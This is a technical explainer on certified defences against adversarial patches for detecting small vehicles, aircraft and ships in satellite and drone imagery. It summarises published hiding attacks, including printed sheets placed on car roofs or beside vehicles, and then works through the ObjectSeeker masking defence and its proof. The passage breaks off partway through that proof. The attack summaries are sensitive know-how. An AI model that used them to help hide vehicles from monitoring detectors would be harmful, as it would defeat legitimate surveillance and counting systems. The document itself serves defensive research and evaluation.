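# Certified patch robustness for small targets in overhead and aerial imagery

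## Overhead images, adversarial patches and what a certificate promises

Certified patch robustness is a mathematical guarantee that an image-recognition system will still give a correct answer for a particular image after an attacker replaces a limited region of it with any pattern at all. Researchers call such a region an adversarial patch. In the physical world, the attacker would usually print the pattern on a sheet and fix it to an object or lay it on the ground nearby.

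Most research on these guarantees uses ground-level photographs, in which a person or a car often fills a good part of the frame. In images from satellites, aircraft and drones, a car may span fifteen pixels, and one scene may hold hundreds of cars. Governments and companies use software to find and count objects in these images. *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars* (Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues, 2016) mentions investors who count cars in retailers' car parks and governments that monitor traffic, and *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) adds farming and disaster relief. Anyone who doesn't want a vehicle counted has a motive to interfere, and putting a printed sheet on the roof is a cheap way to try.

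### How a detector works and how researchers score it

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with four coordinates that mark its edges, a class label such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object and then label each region. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family skip the proposals and predict boxes directly over a dense grid of positions. Both designs produce several overlapping candidates for the same object, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident candidate and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. The detector outputs only the boxes above a confidence threshold set by the operator, so an attacker can remove an object from the output by pushing its confidence just below that threshold.

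To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that human annotators have drawn. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A detection counts as correct if its label matches and its IoU with the annotated box passes a threshold, often 0.5. The same position error lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. If a car fills a box of 15 by 6 pixels and the detector returns a box of the same size shifted two pixels right and two pixels down, the boxes share 13 × 4 = 52 pixels and together cover 128. The IoU is 0.41, so the detection fails at a threshold of 0.5. If the car fills 90 by 36 pixels, the same shift gives an IoU of 0.86.

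Recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. If a scene contains 100 annotated cars and the detector returns 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, its recall is 80% and its precision 89%. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this tradeoff as the average of the precision values at recall levels from 0 to 1, and mean average precision averages AP over the object classes.

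Some benchmarks also average over IoU thresholds. VisDrone, a collection of drone images from 14 Chinese cities, uses ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020, *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge*). The best entry in its 2020 competition reached an AP of 34.57% without any attack. The paper lists the extremely small scale of the objects among the dataset's hardest features.

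### How many pixels a vehicle spans

Ground sample distance is the length on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels, in metres per pixel. Dividing an object's length by this figure gives its length in pixels. The word "resolution" is ambiguous in this literature. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) uses it both for image crops of 512 by 512 pixels and for the 30 cm of ground that each pixel covers. An image can have many pixels in total but only a few on each car.

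Ground sample distance varies a lot between sources. DOTA, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, includes images from the Chinese satellites Gaofen-2 (0.81 m per pixel) and Jilin-1 (0.72 m), aerial photographs by CycloMedia (0.1 m), and Google Earth images at 0.1 to 4.5 m. At 4.5 m per pixel, an ordinary car is about one pixel long.

Two other datasets fall between these extremes. COWC (Cars Overhead with Context), by Mundhenk and colleagues, contains 32,716 cars in aerial images of six places, all rescaled to 0.15 m per pixel. At that scale, the cars measure 24 to 48 pixels. xView (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, *xView*, 2018) uses WorldView-3 satellite images with a ground sample distance of 0.3 m, at which a car covers roughly 13 by 7 pixels, according to *A Comparison of Super-Resolution and Nearest Neighbors Interpolation Applied to Object Detection* (2019). Drone images have no fixed scale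 because drones photograph from different heights and angles.

*Small Object Detection* (Nikouei, Baroutian and colleagues, 2025) collects several definitions of "small". In COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, an object is small if its area is less than 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. Other researchers call an object small if it occupies less than 1% of the image. Targets in satellite video often measure less than 20 by 20 pixels. A car of 13 by 7 pixels has an area of 91 pixels, less than a tenth of COCO's limit.

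Overhead scenes are also crowded. *DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017) reports an average of 67.1 annotated objects per image in the benchmark's first version, against 7.19 in COCO, and 57% of the DOTA objects were between 10 and 50 pixels high. The second version has 1,793,658 objects in 11,268 images, which raised the average to 159 per image, and 77% of its objects fall in that size band. About two thirds are small vehicles, and a single crop of 1024 by 1024 pixels can hold up to 1,000 objects. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Object Detection* (2019) reports that VisDrone's training images average 54 objects each and that 82.4% of them hold more than 20. xView has over a million objects in some 1,400 square kilometres, or around 700 per square kilometre.

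Objects in satellite images cluster in places such as car parks and harbours, but nearly all of a frame is background. Ding and colleagues found that annotated objects cover only 1.6% of the pixels in DOTA's second version, and 0.3% in its Gaofen-2 and Jilin-1 images.

### Patches, hiding attacks and threat models

Formally, an adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image whose pixels the attacker chooses freely. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, the paper that introduced a certified defence of that name for object detectors, write the attacked image as

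x′ = x ⊙ r + x″ ⊙ (1 − r)

Here x is the original image and x″ is whatever content the attacker wants. The grid r has the same height and width as the image, with 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker can give the pixels inside the patch any values, including colours no printer could produce, but can't change the rest of the image.

This literature mostly concerns the hiding attack, in which a patch makes the detector miss an object that is present. Other attacks make the detector mislabel an object or report one that is not there. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes a typical hiding attack. The attacker knows the detector's architecture and parameters and adjusts the patch step by step to lower the detector's highest "objectness" score, its estimate that a box contains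 any object. Extra terms in the calculation keep the colours printable and the pattern smooth. The attacker then prints the patch and puts it on the car's roof or on the ground around the car.

A patch on the ground can work because a detector uses pixels around a car as well as the car's own. In modern networks, each internal feature depends on a wide area of the input, called its receptive field. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of certified defences, gives the example of ResNet-50, a common image network with a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels. At 0.3 m per pixel, that covers a square of ground about 145 m wide, so in principle a few altered pixels can affect features for cars far down the street. The size of the effect in practice has to be measured by experiment, and the survey notes that the effective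 receptive field is much smaller than the theoretical one.

The threat model is the set of stated limits on the number, size, shape and placement of the attacker's patches. Most certified defences assume one small patch, which excludes some attacks that people have carried out on real cars. For example, one of Woo and Lee's ground layouts uses three separate strips of paper.

For overhead images, it makes more sense to fix the patch size in metres and convert it to pixels than to state it as a share of the image, as work on ground-level photographs usually does. The main ObjectSeeker experiments use a square covering 1% of the pixels, which is about 102 pixels wide on a 1024 by 1024 frame. That is 31 m on the ground at 0.3 m per pixel and 5 m at 0.05 m per pixel, so at either resolution the patch could cover a whole car. No detector can find a completely hidden object, so a guarantee against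 a patch of that size placed on the car is impossible. The patch would also have a larger area than all the annotated objects in an average Gaofen-2 or Jilin-1 scene combined.

### A car and a sheet of paper

The example for that conversion is a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide with a printed sheet of 1.2 by 0.84 m on its roof. The sheet is nearly the size of the roof patch that Woo and Lee printed on standard A0 paper (1189 by 841 mm). Its area is 12% of the car's whichever camera is used, but its share of the frame depends on the camera.

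| Ground sample distance | Car, in pixels | Sheet, in pixels | Ground width of a 1024-pixel frame | Sheet's share of that frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 90 × 36 | 24 × 16.8 | 51 m | 0.038% |
| 0.10 m | 45 × 18 | 12 × 8.4 | 102 m | 0.0096% |
| 0.15 m | 30 × 12 | 8 × 5.6 | 154 m | 0.0043% |
| 0.30 m | 15 × 6 | 4 × 2.8 | 307 m | 0.0011% |
| 0.81 m | 5.6 × 2.2 | 1.5 × 1.0 | 829 m | 0.00015% |

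The car's size of 15 by 6 pixels at 0.3 m is close to the 13 by 7 quoted for xView. At 0.05 m the car covers 3,240 pixels, well above COCO's limit for a small object, but it fills only 0.3% of the frame, so it is still small by the relative definition.

A real sheet does not line up with the pixel grid. At 0.3 m per pixel, a sheet 4 pixels long and 2.8 wide can touch 5 columns and 4 rows, or 20 pixels, which is 22% of the car's 90 instead of 12%. At 0.05 m the effect is small, since the sheet touches at most 450 of the car's 3,240 pixels, or 14%. A guarantee for the paper has to cover every pixel it touches, so in the coarse image the defender must cover nearly twice the nominal area. Camera blur would add to this.

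### Tested defences and certified ones

Many defences against patches are heuristic. Their designers test them against known attacks, most of which fail, and report the success rate. But an attacker can then study the defence and design a patch around it, and the reported rate does not bound how well such an adaptive attack will do.

A certificate replaces testing against a list of attacks with a proof that, for one image and one threat model, no patch within the limits can change the protected result, however much the attacker knows about the defence. In the notation of the survey by Xiang and colleagues, the robust model's output F\*(x′) must equal the desired output O(x) for all x′ in A(x), the set of every image the attacker could produce from x. This set is too large to check image by image, since a single patch of 20 pixels with three colour channels of 256 levels allows 256⁶⁰ patterns.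 Certified defences avoid this search by limiting which parts of the computation a patch can affect, for instance by blanking different regions in copies of the image so that at least one copy contains no trace of the patch.

A certificate also helps the defender in one respect, because it covers an attacker stronger than any real one. The attacker in the proof sets each pixel in the region directly, while Woo and Lee's attacker has to account for ink, weather and camera angle.

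The guarantee is only as broad as its terms, however. Certified defences for detectors generally protect a weaker result than a well-placed box. Xiang and colleagues define the protected result in ObjectSeeker with intersection over area (IoA), which divides the shared area by the area of the first box alone:

IoA(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The certificate holds if, whatever the patch contains, the detector outputs some box with the right label and an IoA above a threshold T, where IoA is the fraction of the annotated box that the detector's box covers. A box of 30 by 12 pixels drawn around a car of 15 by 6 has an IoA of 1, since it covers the whole car, but an IoU of only 0.25. In the main experiments T is 0, so a box that overlaps any part of the object is enough. That standard is reasonable for detecting that a vehicle is there but poor for counting cars parked side by side. The certificate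 does not cover false boxes that the attacker adds.

Certified recall is the share of annotated objects for which the certificate holds. It depends on the confidence threshold, because a detector that finds more objects in clean images has more objects to certify. Researchers therefore report it at a stated clean recall, the recall without any attack. If a detector finds 80 of 100 annotated cars in clean images and the certificate holds for 30, its certified recall is 30% at a clean recall of 80%. ObjectSeeker's certification needs the annotated boxes, which an operator does not have for a new image. Certified recall therefore estimates how often the guarantee would hold on similar images, but it does not show which detections in a new image are safe.

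The figure also depends on where the patch may go. Xiang and colleagues distinguish three sets of locations. An over-patch has at least one pixel inside the object's bounding box. A far-patch is more than 10% of the image's height and width away from the object along the respective axes. A close-patch is any patch in between. On a 1024-pixel frame the 10% margin is 102 pixels, which covers 31 m of ground at 0.3 m per pixel and 5 m at 0.05 m per pixel. A sheet lying 10 m clear of the car along both axes is therefore a close-patch in the coarser image and a far-patch in the finer one.

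The over-patch category is also less clear in overhead views. ObjectSeeker's boxes have horizontal and vertical sides, while cars seen from above point in every direction. A car of 4.5 by 1.8 m parked at 45 degrees needs an upright box about 4.5 m square, and nearly 60% of that box is ground. A sheet on the tarmac near the car's corner can therefore count as an over-patch without touching the vehicle. The roof sheet is an over-patch at any angle, and over-patches are the difficult case. In the ObjectSeeker experiments, certified recall against a patch at any location in the image was identical to certified recall against over-patches alone.

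## What patches have done to aerial vehicle detectors

Most published attacks on overhead detectors put the patch on the target, which is the hardest placement to certify. Some reported attacks suppress almost every detection, and others almost none. Part of that spread comes from the targets, which range from airliners to pickup trucks. Much of the rest seems to come from how each team measured success and whether it compared the patch with a non-adversarial one of the same size.

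### Patches scaled to aircraft and ships

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, tested whether a small pattern laid on a parked plane could replace a camouflage net. They cut DOTA images into crops of 1024 by 1024 pixels and attacked a YOLOv2 detector trained on that dataset. They pasted the patch digitally onto every plane in 850 test images and scaled it to each plane's bounding box. The largest patch was 20% of the box's width and height, or 4% of its area. They used the detector's own detections on clean images as ground truth, so AP without a patch is 100% by definition.

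The large patch cut AP to 5.6%. At the confidence setting where one detection in five is a false alarm, the detector found no planes. A square of random coloured noise of the same size cut AP to 52.3%, so about half of the loss came from covering part of the plane. A patch with a quarter of that area cut AP to 37.8%, while noise of that size only cut it to 94.0%, so nearly all of the smaller patch's damage came from its pattern.

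Splitting the small patch into two with about the same total area did not help the attacker, and muting its colours made it much weaker. When the team shrank the large pattern to the small patch's size without optimising it again, it lowered AP by 23.6 points more than noise did, compared with 56.2 points for the pattern designed at that size. One printed sheet would cover a larger share of a fighter than of an airliner, so an attacker who prints a single size would face a similar loss of effect. The team did not test a printed patch.

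*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) compared more detectors, again with aircraft as targets. The largest drops in AP were 87.86% in white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the detector's internals, and 85.48% in black-box attacks, where the attacker does not. Lian and colleagues scaled the patch to cover the same share of every aircraft. They also reported that printed patches still fooled the detectors in reduced-scale physical tests.

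*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) later reran the Lian attack on 407 aircraft from another dataset, DIOR, and found that its success depended heavily on the detector. Faster R-CNN missed 89.4% of the aircraft, while YOLOv5u, a one-stage model, missed 59.0%. The paper's own attack puts four small squares of solid colour on each aircraft, with a patch ratio of 0.15. The basic version made detectors miss 70.8% to 95.1% of the aircraft, depending on the model, compared with 3.0% to 11.3% for random noise patches. Guo and colleagues also stuck squares of coloured paper on four metal model planes and photographed them with a fixed camera. YOLOv5u missed all four, which shows that the attack can work with paper patches, but four planes are too few to estimate a success rate.

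Ships have been somewhat harder to hide. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, attacked three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector with a patch-to-ship size ratio of 0.12. Their patches hid 49.3% to 58.0% of the ships, compared with 7.1% to 10.5% for random patches. The researchers suggest that a patch this small relative to a ship rarely covers the ship's key features.

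The team first discarded every ship that filled less than 0.05% of its image, so that each remaining ship had room for a patch. A 15 by 6 pixel car would fill 0.022% of their 640 by 640 pixel input, so the same rule would have removed it. The aircraft in Guo and colleagues' test measured roughly 30 by 30 to 300 by 300 pixels. Results from either experiment may not carry over to a car in a satellite image.

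### Printed patches on and around cars

Two of the earliest tests of printed patches on cars, both described in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), led to different conclusions. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Andrew Du and colleagues installed printed patches on and near cars and reported that the attack carried over from the computer to the real scene. In the 2022 *Empirical Evaluation* of printed patches against overhead detectors, Gavin Hartnett and colleagues found the attack substantially harder than earlier work had suggested and concluded that the real threat may be lower.

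Woo and Lee trained a YOLOv3 detector on COWC and used it to compare patches on the roof with patches on the ground. The roof patch covers 1.0 square metre. The main ground layout has three strips, placed on three sides of the car. Each strip is printed at 3.2 by 0.2 m, so together they cover 1.9 square metres, nearly twice the area of the roof patch. A second ground layout has only the two side strips.

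In the digital tests, the researchers pasted the patches into street images and measured the percentage drop in each car's objectness score. The three strips lowered the score by 85.51% on average, the roof patch by 72.59% and the two side strips by 67.43%. However, the roof patch lowered mean average precision more than the three strips did, from 56.22% without a patch to 5.98%, compared with 7.46% for the strips. The two measures can disagree because average precision also depends on how well each box fits its car and how it ranks against false detections.

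For the printed tests, Woo and Lee used images taken from about 40 m up and from a drone at about 60 m. They divided the average objectness score with a patch by the average score without one, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. In the street scene, the roof sheet gave ratios between 0.197 and 0.343, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. The strips gave 0.429 for one car and 0.748 for another. In the car park, the roof sheet's ratios ranged from 0.208 to 0.746.

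If a detector scores a car at 0.9 and the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, a ratio of 0.25 lowers the score to 0.23 and the car disappears from the output. With a ratio of 0.748, the score is 0.67 and the detector still reports the car. The published ratios are averages over many video frames, so we can't tell from them how often the detector missed a car.

Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to the roof sheet staying aligned with the car, while small placement errors, changes of viewpoint and partial occlusion alter how strips on the ground line up with it. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Their printed results also cover few vehicles and include no random control sheet. The caption of their printed-results table cites Du and colleagues, so the two studies may share measurements and should not count as independent confirmation.

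### A meaningless sheet as a control

Any sheet on a car's roof hides part of the car and changes its appearance, so a detector may miss the car even if the sheet's pattern isn't optimised. To separate this effect from that of the optimised pattern, researchers use a size-matched control, a sheet of the same size in the same place without an optimised pattern. The table compares average precision, in percent, from four of the studies. The last column is the fall caused by the random patch divided by the fall caused by the optimised patch.

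| Study | Target and patch | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Random patch's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | Planes, 4% of the box, on top | 100 | 52.3 | 5.6 | 51% |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Planes, 1% of the box, on top | 100 | 94.0 | 37.8 | 10% |
| Woo and Lee | Cars, roof sheet | 56.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 72% |
| Woo and Lee | Cars, three strips on the ground | 56.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 | 59% |
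| Liu and colleagues | Ships, YOLOv5-M | 99.0 | 92.7 | 38.5 | 10% |
| Guo and colleagues | Aircraft, YOLOv5u, basic version | 98.2 | 96.9 | 21.5 | 2% |

Random patterns alone caused between 2% and 72% of the fall in average precision, and the share is highest for cars. Woo and Lee attribute most of the drop in detection to the optimised patterns rather than to simple occlusion or placement. Their objectness figures support this, since a random roof sheet lowered objectness by 29.06% and the optimised one by 72.59%. Their average precision figures do not, because the random roof sheet alone caused nearly three quarters of the fall. The share is a rough measure, because once a random sheet has removed most of the detections, an optimised one can only remove those that are left.

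Shrestha and colleagues built their experiment around a control, an ordinary cargo marking with no optimised pattern. They rendered a simulated city from the air and tested a decal two metres square, about four times the area of Woo and Lee's roof sheet, on a box truck and two pickups. The 2,534 test views cover heights from 19 to 63 m and angles from straight overhead to 70 degrees off vertical. For each detector, they took the views in which it found the vehicle without a decal and calculated the share in which it missed the vehicle with one. Subtracting the control's miss rate from the optimised decal's gives the attack's net success.

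One decal was optimised with a standard grid of colours, and a second with only the colours that the printer could reproduce, which were about 46% less saturated. The table gives each decal's failure rates from a single optimisation run.

| Detector | Control decal | Optimised, standard colours | Optimised, printer's colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
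| FCOS | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.053 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.041 |

The highest net success is 0.026, for YOLOv8n with the standard colours, so the optimised pattern hid 2.6 more vehicles per hundred than a plain marking. The lowest is 0.004, for FCOS with the printer's colours. Shrestha and colleagues attribute between half and nine tenths of the raw failure rate to the mere presence of an object. That range fits three of the detectors, but for Faster R-CNN the control accounts for only about a third. In repeated runs, the standard colours were clearly stronger on FCOS and YOLOv8n, but the difference on the other two detectors was too small to rely on.

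These rates are far below those in the other studies, for several possible reasons. A single decal had to work on different vehicles, from every height and angle, while keeping to a limited palette and resembling a cargo marking. The team optimised it jointly against RetinaNet and a segmentation model, which labels each pixel of an image as vehicle or background, but not against the other three detectors. The restrictions clearly weakened the attack. In a matched comparison on the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, with a smaller decal, the success rate was 0.042 with no restrictions and 0.001 with all of them.

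The same decals did much better against some segmentation models. Net success reached 0.596 for one, though that model found only 27% of the vehicles in clean images. So although one printable, all-purpose decal barely beat a plain marking against the detectors, that result doesn't establish that detectors resist patches in general.

An added object can even make a vehicle easier to find. SegFormer-B0 tended to miss much of the box truck's featureless body, but a plain grey square on the roof brought its output closer to the truck's true outline in 96% of the views.

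Control results are a useful early sign of how hard a certificate will be to obtain, although the certificate itself needs no control because it covers every pattern, including a blank sheet. Even if a defence finds the patch and blanks it perfectly, the detector still has to recognise a car with part of its roof missing. If a random sheet already lowers mean average precision from 56% to 20%, as in Woo and Lee's digital tests, removing the adversarial pattern will probably not bring most of the detections back unless the defender also trains the detector on partly covered cars. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the control made the detectors miss at most 5% of the vehicles they had found, so those detectors could evidently cope with a covered roof.

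Controls also matter in tests of uncertified defences. Shrestha and colleagues point out that without a control, evaluators may credit a defence with stopping an adversarial effect when any added object would have caused part of it.

### Twenty-one photographs and an upper bound

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decal and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs, one with the decal and one without, from the same position and within seconds of each other. A model photographed from close up spans as many pixels as a full-size vehicle photographed from far away, so they could convert each distance into an equivalent altitude. In the 21 pairs that fell within the range of the simulation, RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph, with or without the decal.

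Zero successes do not prove a success rate of zero. The team therefore calculated the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, then n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 0.133 for n = 21. The simulated rate that they compare it with is 0.121, so the test can't distinguish a decal that fails in print from one that works as well as it did in the simulation. Even at a true rate of 0.121, 21 independent trials would produce no successes about 7% of the time.

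The bound should also be looser, because the 21 pairs come from only seven camera poses. If we count each pose as one trial, the same formula gives 0.35. The only success in the session came from a pair that Shrestha and colleagues excluded because its equivalent altitude was below the simulated range. In that photograph the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. They estimate that a conclusive test would need around a hundred pairs and warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

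Their result broadly agrees with that of Hartnett and colleagues, but it does not contradict Woo and Lee's, because the two experiments used different detectors, decals, vehicles and measures of success. A patch that halves a car's average score without ever pushing the score below the detection threshold would count as a strong attack in one experiment and a complete failure in the other.

### Patches beside the target

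A patch can weaken detection without being attached to the vehicle. In Adhikari and colleagues' tests, a patch placed next to a plane and as large as their biggest on-target patch lowered AP to 83.3%, while a noise patch in the same place lowered it to 99.0%. The effect was weak compared with that of the on-target patch, but nearly all of it came from the pattern, since a patch beside the plane hides none of the plane. Lian and colleagues also placed patches outside aircraft and presented this as an advantage for the attacker, who doesn't have to paste anything on the target. Shrestha and colleagues tested only decals on vehicles, but they cite a later study by Lian's group in which a background patch suppressed detection, and they describe the roof as one of several possible places for an attack.

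Woo and Lee's strips are the clearest case for cars. In digital tests on the street scene, they lowered mean average precision almost as far as the roof sheet did. Woo and Lee left the car park out of this comparison because its cars stood so close together that the patches interfered with one another. The printed strips were weaker, but a score ratio of 0.429 could still push many cars below the threshold.

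A threat model that allows patches only on the roof would therefore miss attacks that researchers have already carried out. Allowing one patch anywhere in the image would cover a single sheet on the ground, but not the three strips, because any rectangle that encloses all three also encloses most of the car. Covering the strips requires a threat model with several separate patches, and robustness to several patches is harder to certify than robustness to one.

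### How much of the pattern reaches the camera

Optimised patches usually contain fine, colourful detail, and a distant camera cannot record all of it. Shrestha and colleagues express the limit in texels, the small squares of uniform colour that make up the digital design. The number of texels that fall within one image pixel, measured along one side, is

ρ = R g / s

where R is the number of texels across the patch, s is its width in metres and g is the ground sample distance. Their decal has 256 texels across 2.0 m, so at 0.056 m per pixel ρ is 7.17. The camera blends a block of about seven by seven texels into each pixel, and the decal spans about 36 pixels in the image.

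A camera needs about two pixels to record one light-dark cycle of a pattern. At 0.056 m per pixel, the finest stripes it can record repeat about every 11 cm, and anything finer blurs into an average colour. Shrestha and colleagues therefore removed such detail when designing the decal.

The effect is clearer with Woo and Lee's roof sheet, which is 1.189 m long and has a digital design of 200 by 160 texels. At 0.05 m per pixel, ρ is 8.4 along the length and the sheet covers about 400 pixels. At 0.30 m, ρ is 50 and the sheet covers about 11 pixels, each averaging the colours of nearly 3,000 of the 32,000 texels the attacker designed. The ground strips are only 0.2 m wide, less than one pixel at this resolution, so their colours would also mix with the tarmac's.

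The measured effect of altitude is consistent with this, but only for segmentation. Against SegFormer-B0, with the camera almost straight overhead, Shrestha and colleagues' printer-colour decal succeeded in 69.1% of views from 19 to 30 m, 18.2% from 30 to 40 m, 6.7% from 40 to 50 m and 3.6% from 50 to 63 m, with 55 to 68 views in each range. The vehicle shrinks in the image along with the decal, so the experiment does not isolate the loss of detail. At 60 m the decal still spans about 24 pixels, far more than it would in most satellite images. There was no such trend for RetinaNet, because the optimised decal performed about as well as the control at every altitude.

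Low resolution doesn't stop every attack. The solid squares in Guo and colleagues' experiment have no fine texture to lose, so they should keep much of their effect as long as each one spans a few pixels. Their physical test did not vary the resolution, so we don't know how small the squares can become before the attack fails.

Blur inside the patch region neither breaks nor strengthens a certificate, because the proof already allows any pixel values there. The proof depends on which pixels the patch touches, not on what they contain. At 0.30 m per pixel, an attacker can draw almost nothing on a sheet on the car's roof, but the sheet still hides part of the car.

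In theory, a defender could narrow the threat model to patterns that survive printing and blurring. The proof would then have to account for the patch's content, the printer, the lens and the altitude, and the guarantee would fail if the attacker used a better printer or the drone flew lower.

The certified threat model is also broader than the tests because a certificate covers the worst pattern for one particular image, while a printed patch has to work in whatever image the camera takes. Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of this difference for SegFormer-B0 on 24 views of the two pickups. Their general-purpose printable decal succeeded in 41.7% of the views, and a general-purpose version without the printing restrictions succeeded in 58.3%. When they optimised a separate decal for each view, every attack succeeded, with or without the restrictions.

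The general-purpose printable decal also made the model lose 3.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered. For decals optimised for a single view, the loss was 26.2% with the printing restrictions and 47.0% without them. Attackers on the ground could hardly produce such decals, because they would need to know the exact image in advance. But a certificate must hold against such decals too, so the share of vehicles that a defence can certify may be much lower than the share that survives a printed attack.

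## How masking certifies an object detector

ObjectSeeker runs an ordinary detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part blanked out, aiming to cover the whole patch in at least one copy. The defender doesn't know which copy that is, so ObjectSeeker has to combine the boxes from all of them without letting the attacker delete the correct ones.

### Blanking everything on one side of a line

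A defender who knew that the patch measured 32 by 32 pixels could slide a blank square of that size over the image, and at one position the square would cover the patch exactly. Xiang and colleagues designed ObjectSeeker to work without knowing the patch's size. It draws k vertical and k horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced. For each line, it makes one copy of the image with everything on one side blanked and another with the other side blanked, which gives 4k masked copies. With the default k = 30, the detector runs on 120 masked copies and the original image.

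If a line misses the patch, the whole patch lies on one side, and the copy with that side blanked contains none of the patch. This is true for any patch shape or size, so the operator does not need to enter the patch's dimensions.

The masked copy must also leave enough of the object visible for the detector to recognise it. On a frame of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the spacing rule in the ObjectSeeker paper puts the lines 34 pixels apart. Suppose the 90 by 36 pixel car from the 0.05 m image occupies columns 500 to 589. A printed sheet lies on the ground half a metre beyond its bumper, in columns 600 to 623. One of the lines runs at column 578. Blanking everything from that column rightwards removes the sheet and leaves 78 of the car's 90 columns visible, or 87%.

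If the sheet lies in the middle of the roof, in columns 533 to 556, the line at column 544 cuts through it, so neither of that line's copies removes the whole sheet. The nearest vertical lines that miss it are at columns 510 and 578. Blanking everything left of 578 leaves 12 columns of the car, and blanking everything from 510 rightwards leaves 10. The horizontal lines leave at most four rows. The detector would have to recognise the car from a strip at one end that makes up 13% of its area, whereas a blank rectangle the size of the sheet would have left 87% of the car visible. ObjectSeeker blanks everything on one side of a line so that it doesn't need to know the size of the patch.

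### Combining the boxes

In an image without a patch, the detector would find the same car in dozens of the masked copies, so the duplicate boxes have to be removed. When Xiang and colleagues left out this step, precision was very low.

To remove duplicates, ObjectSeeker compares the boxes detected in masked copies of the image (masked boxes) with those detected in the original (base boxes). It deletes a masked box if more than a fraction τ of its area, 0.6 by default, lies inside a single base box with the same label. The test uses this fraction, called intersection over area (IoA), instead of IoU because masked boxes often cover only the visible part of an object. A masked box around the rear third of a car has an IoU of only 0.33 with a box around the whole car, but its IoA is 1, so it is deleted as a duplicate.

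In an image without a patch, nearly all the masked boxes disappear at this stage, and the output is close to the undefended detector's. If a patch has hidden the car in the original image, the car has no base box over it, and the masked boxes remain. ObjectSeeker then groups the remaining boxes, putting two together when at least 90% of one lies inside the other, and replaces each group with the union of its boxes.

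Masked boxes also have to pass a stricter confidence test than base boxes. If γ_b is the threshold for base boxes, the threshold for masked boxes is

γ_m = max(α, γ_b + (1 − γ_b) β)

where α and β are constants that the defender sets for each detector and dataset. For the detector YOLOR on the COCO photographs, Xiang and colleagues used α = 0.7 and β = 0.5. With γ_b at 0.2, the masked threshold is 0.7, so the detector has to be at least 70% confident of an object when part of it is blank. On VOC, an older and easier benchmark of everyday photographs, α was 0.8. Lower values would let the defence certify more objects, but the output would contain more false boxes.

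### Checking every patch position

The certification procedure takes a clean image, the annotated box of one object, and a list of every region the patch might occupy, such as all positions of a square of a given size. For each region, it selects the masks that cover the region completely and checks whether the detector, run on the masked images, returns at least one box that is certain to survive the merging step. It certifies the object if and only if it finds such a box for every region, including regions where an attacker would be unlikely to put a patch.

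The procedure never has to look at an attacked image. In the notation used earlier for the attacked image, r is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere. Let m be a mask that is 0 where it blanks the image and 1 elsewhere. If the mask covers the whole patch, m is 0 wherever r is 0, and so

x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ r ⊙ m + x″ ⊙ (1 − r) ⊙ m = x ⊙ m

The masked copy of the attacked image is identical to the masked copy of the clean image, so the detector returns the same boxes for both, whatever the attacker put in x″.

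A square patch covering 1% of a 1024 × 1024 frame has some 850,000 possible positions. But the masked copies of the clean image don't depend on where the patch is, so the defender needs only 120 masked detector runs and can reuse the results for every position.

ObjectSeeker does not need the patch size to run, but its certificates depend on that size because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, nobody can certify a defence against an attacker with unlimited means.

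### Why the good box survives

The patch is visible in the original image, so the attacker can influence every base box. The attacker can also influence every box from a masked copy that leaves some of the patch showing. The attacker can't change the good masked box, but could try to have it deleted by making the detector produce a base box that overlaps it. The proof shows that any base box that could cause this deletion must cover part of the object.

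Let G be the annotated box of the object, M the good masked box and B a base box that deletes it. ObjectSeeker deletes M only if more than a fraction τ of M lies inside B, which means

|M ∩ B| > τ |M|

Some of this shared area may lie outside the object, but never more than the part of M that is outside the object, written |M \ G|. The rest of the shared area lies inside both B and G, so

|B ∩ G| ≥ |M ∩ B| − |M \ G| > τ |M| − |M \ G|

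Dividing by the area of the object gives the bound:

IoA(G, B) > (τ |M| − |M \ G|) / |G|

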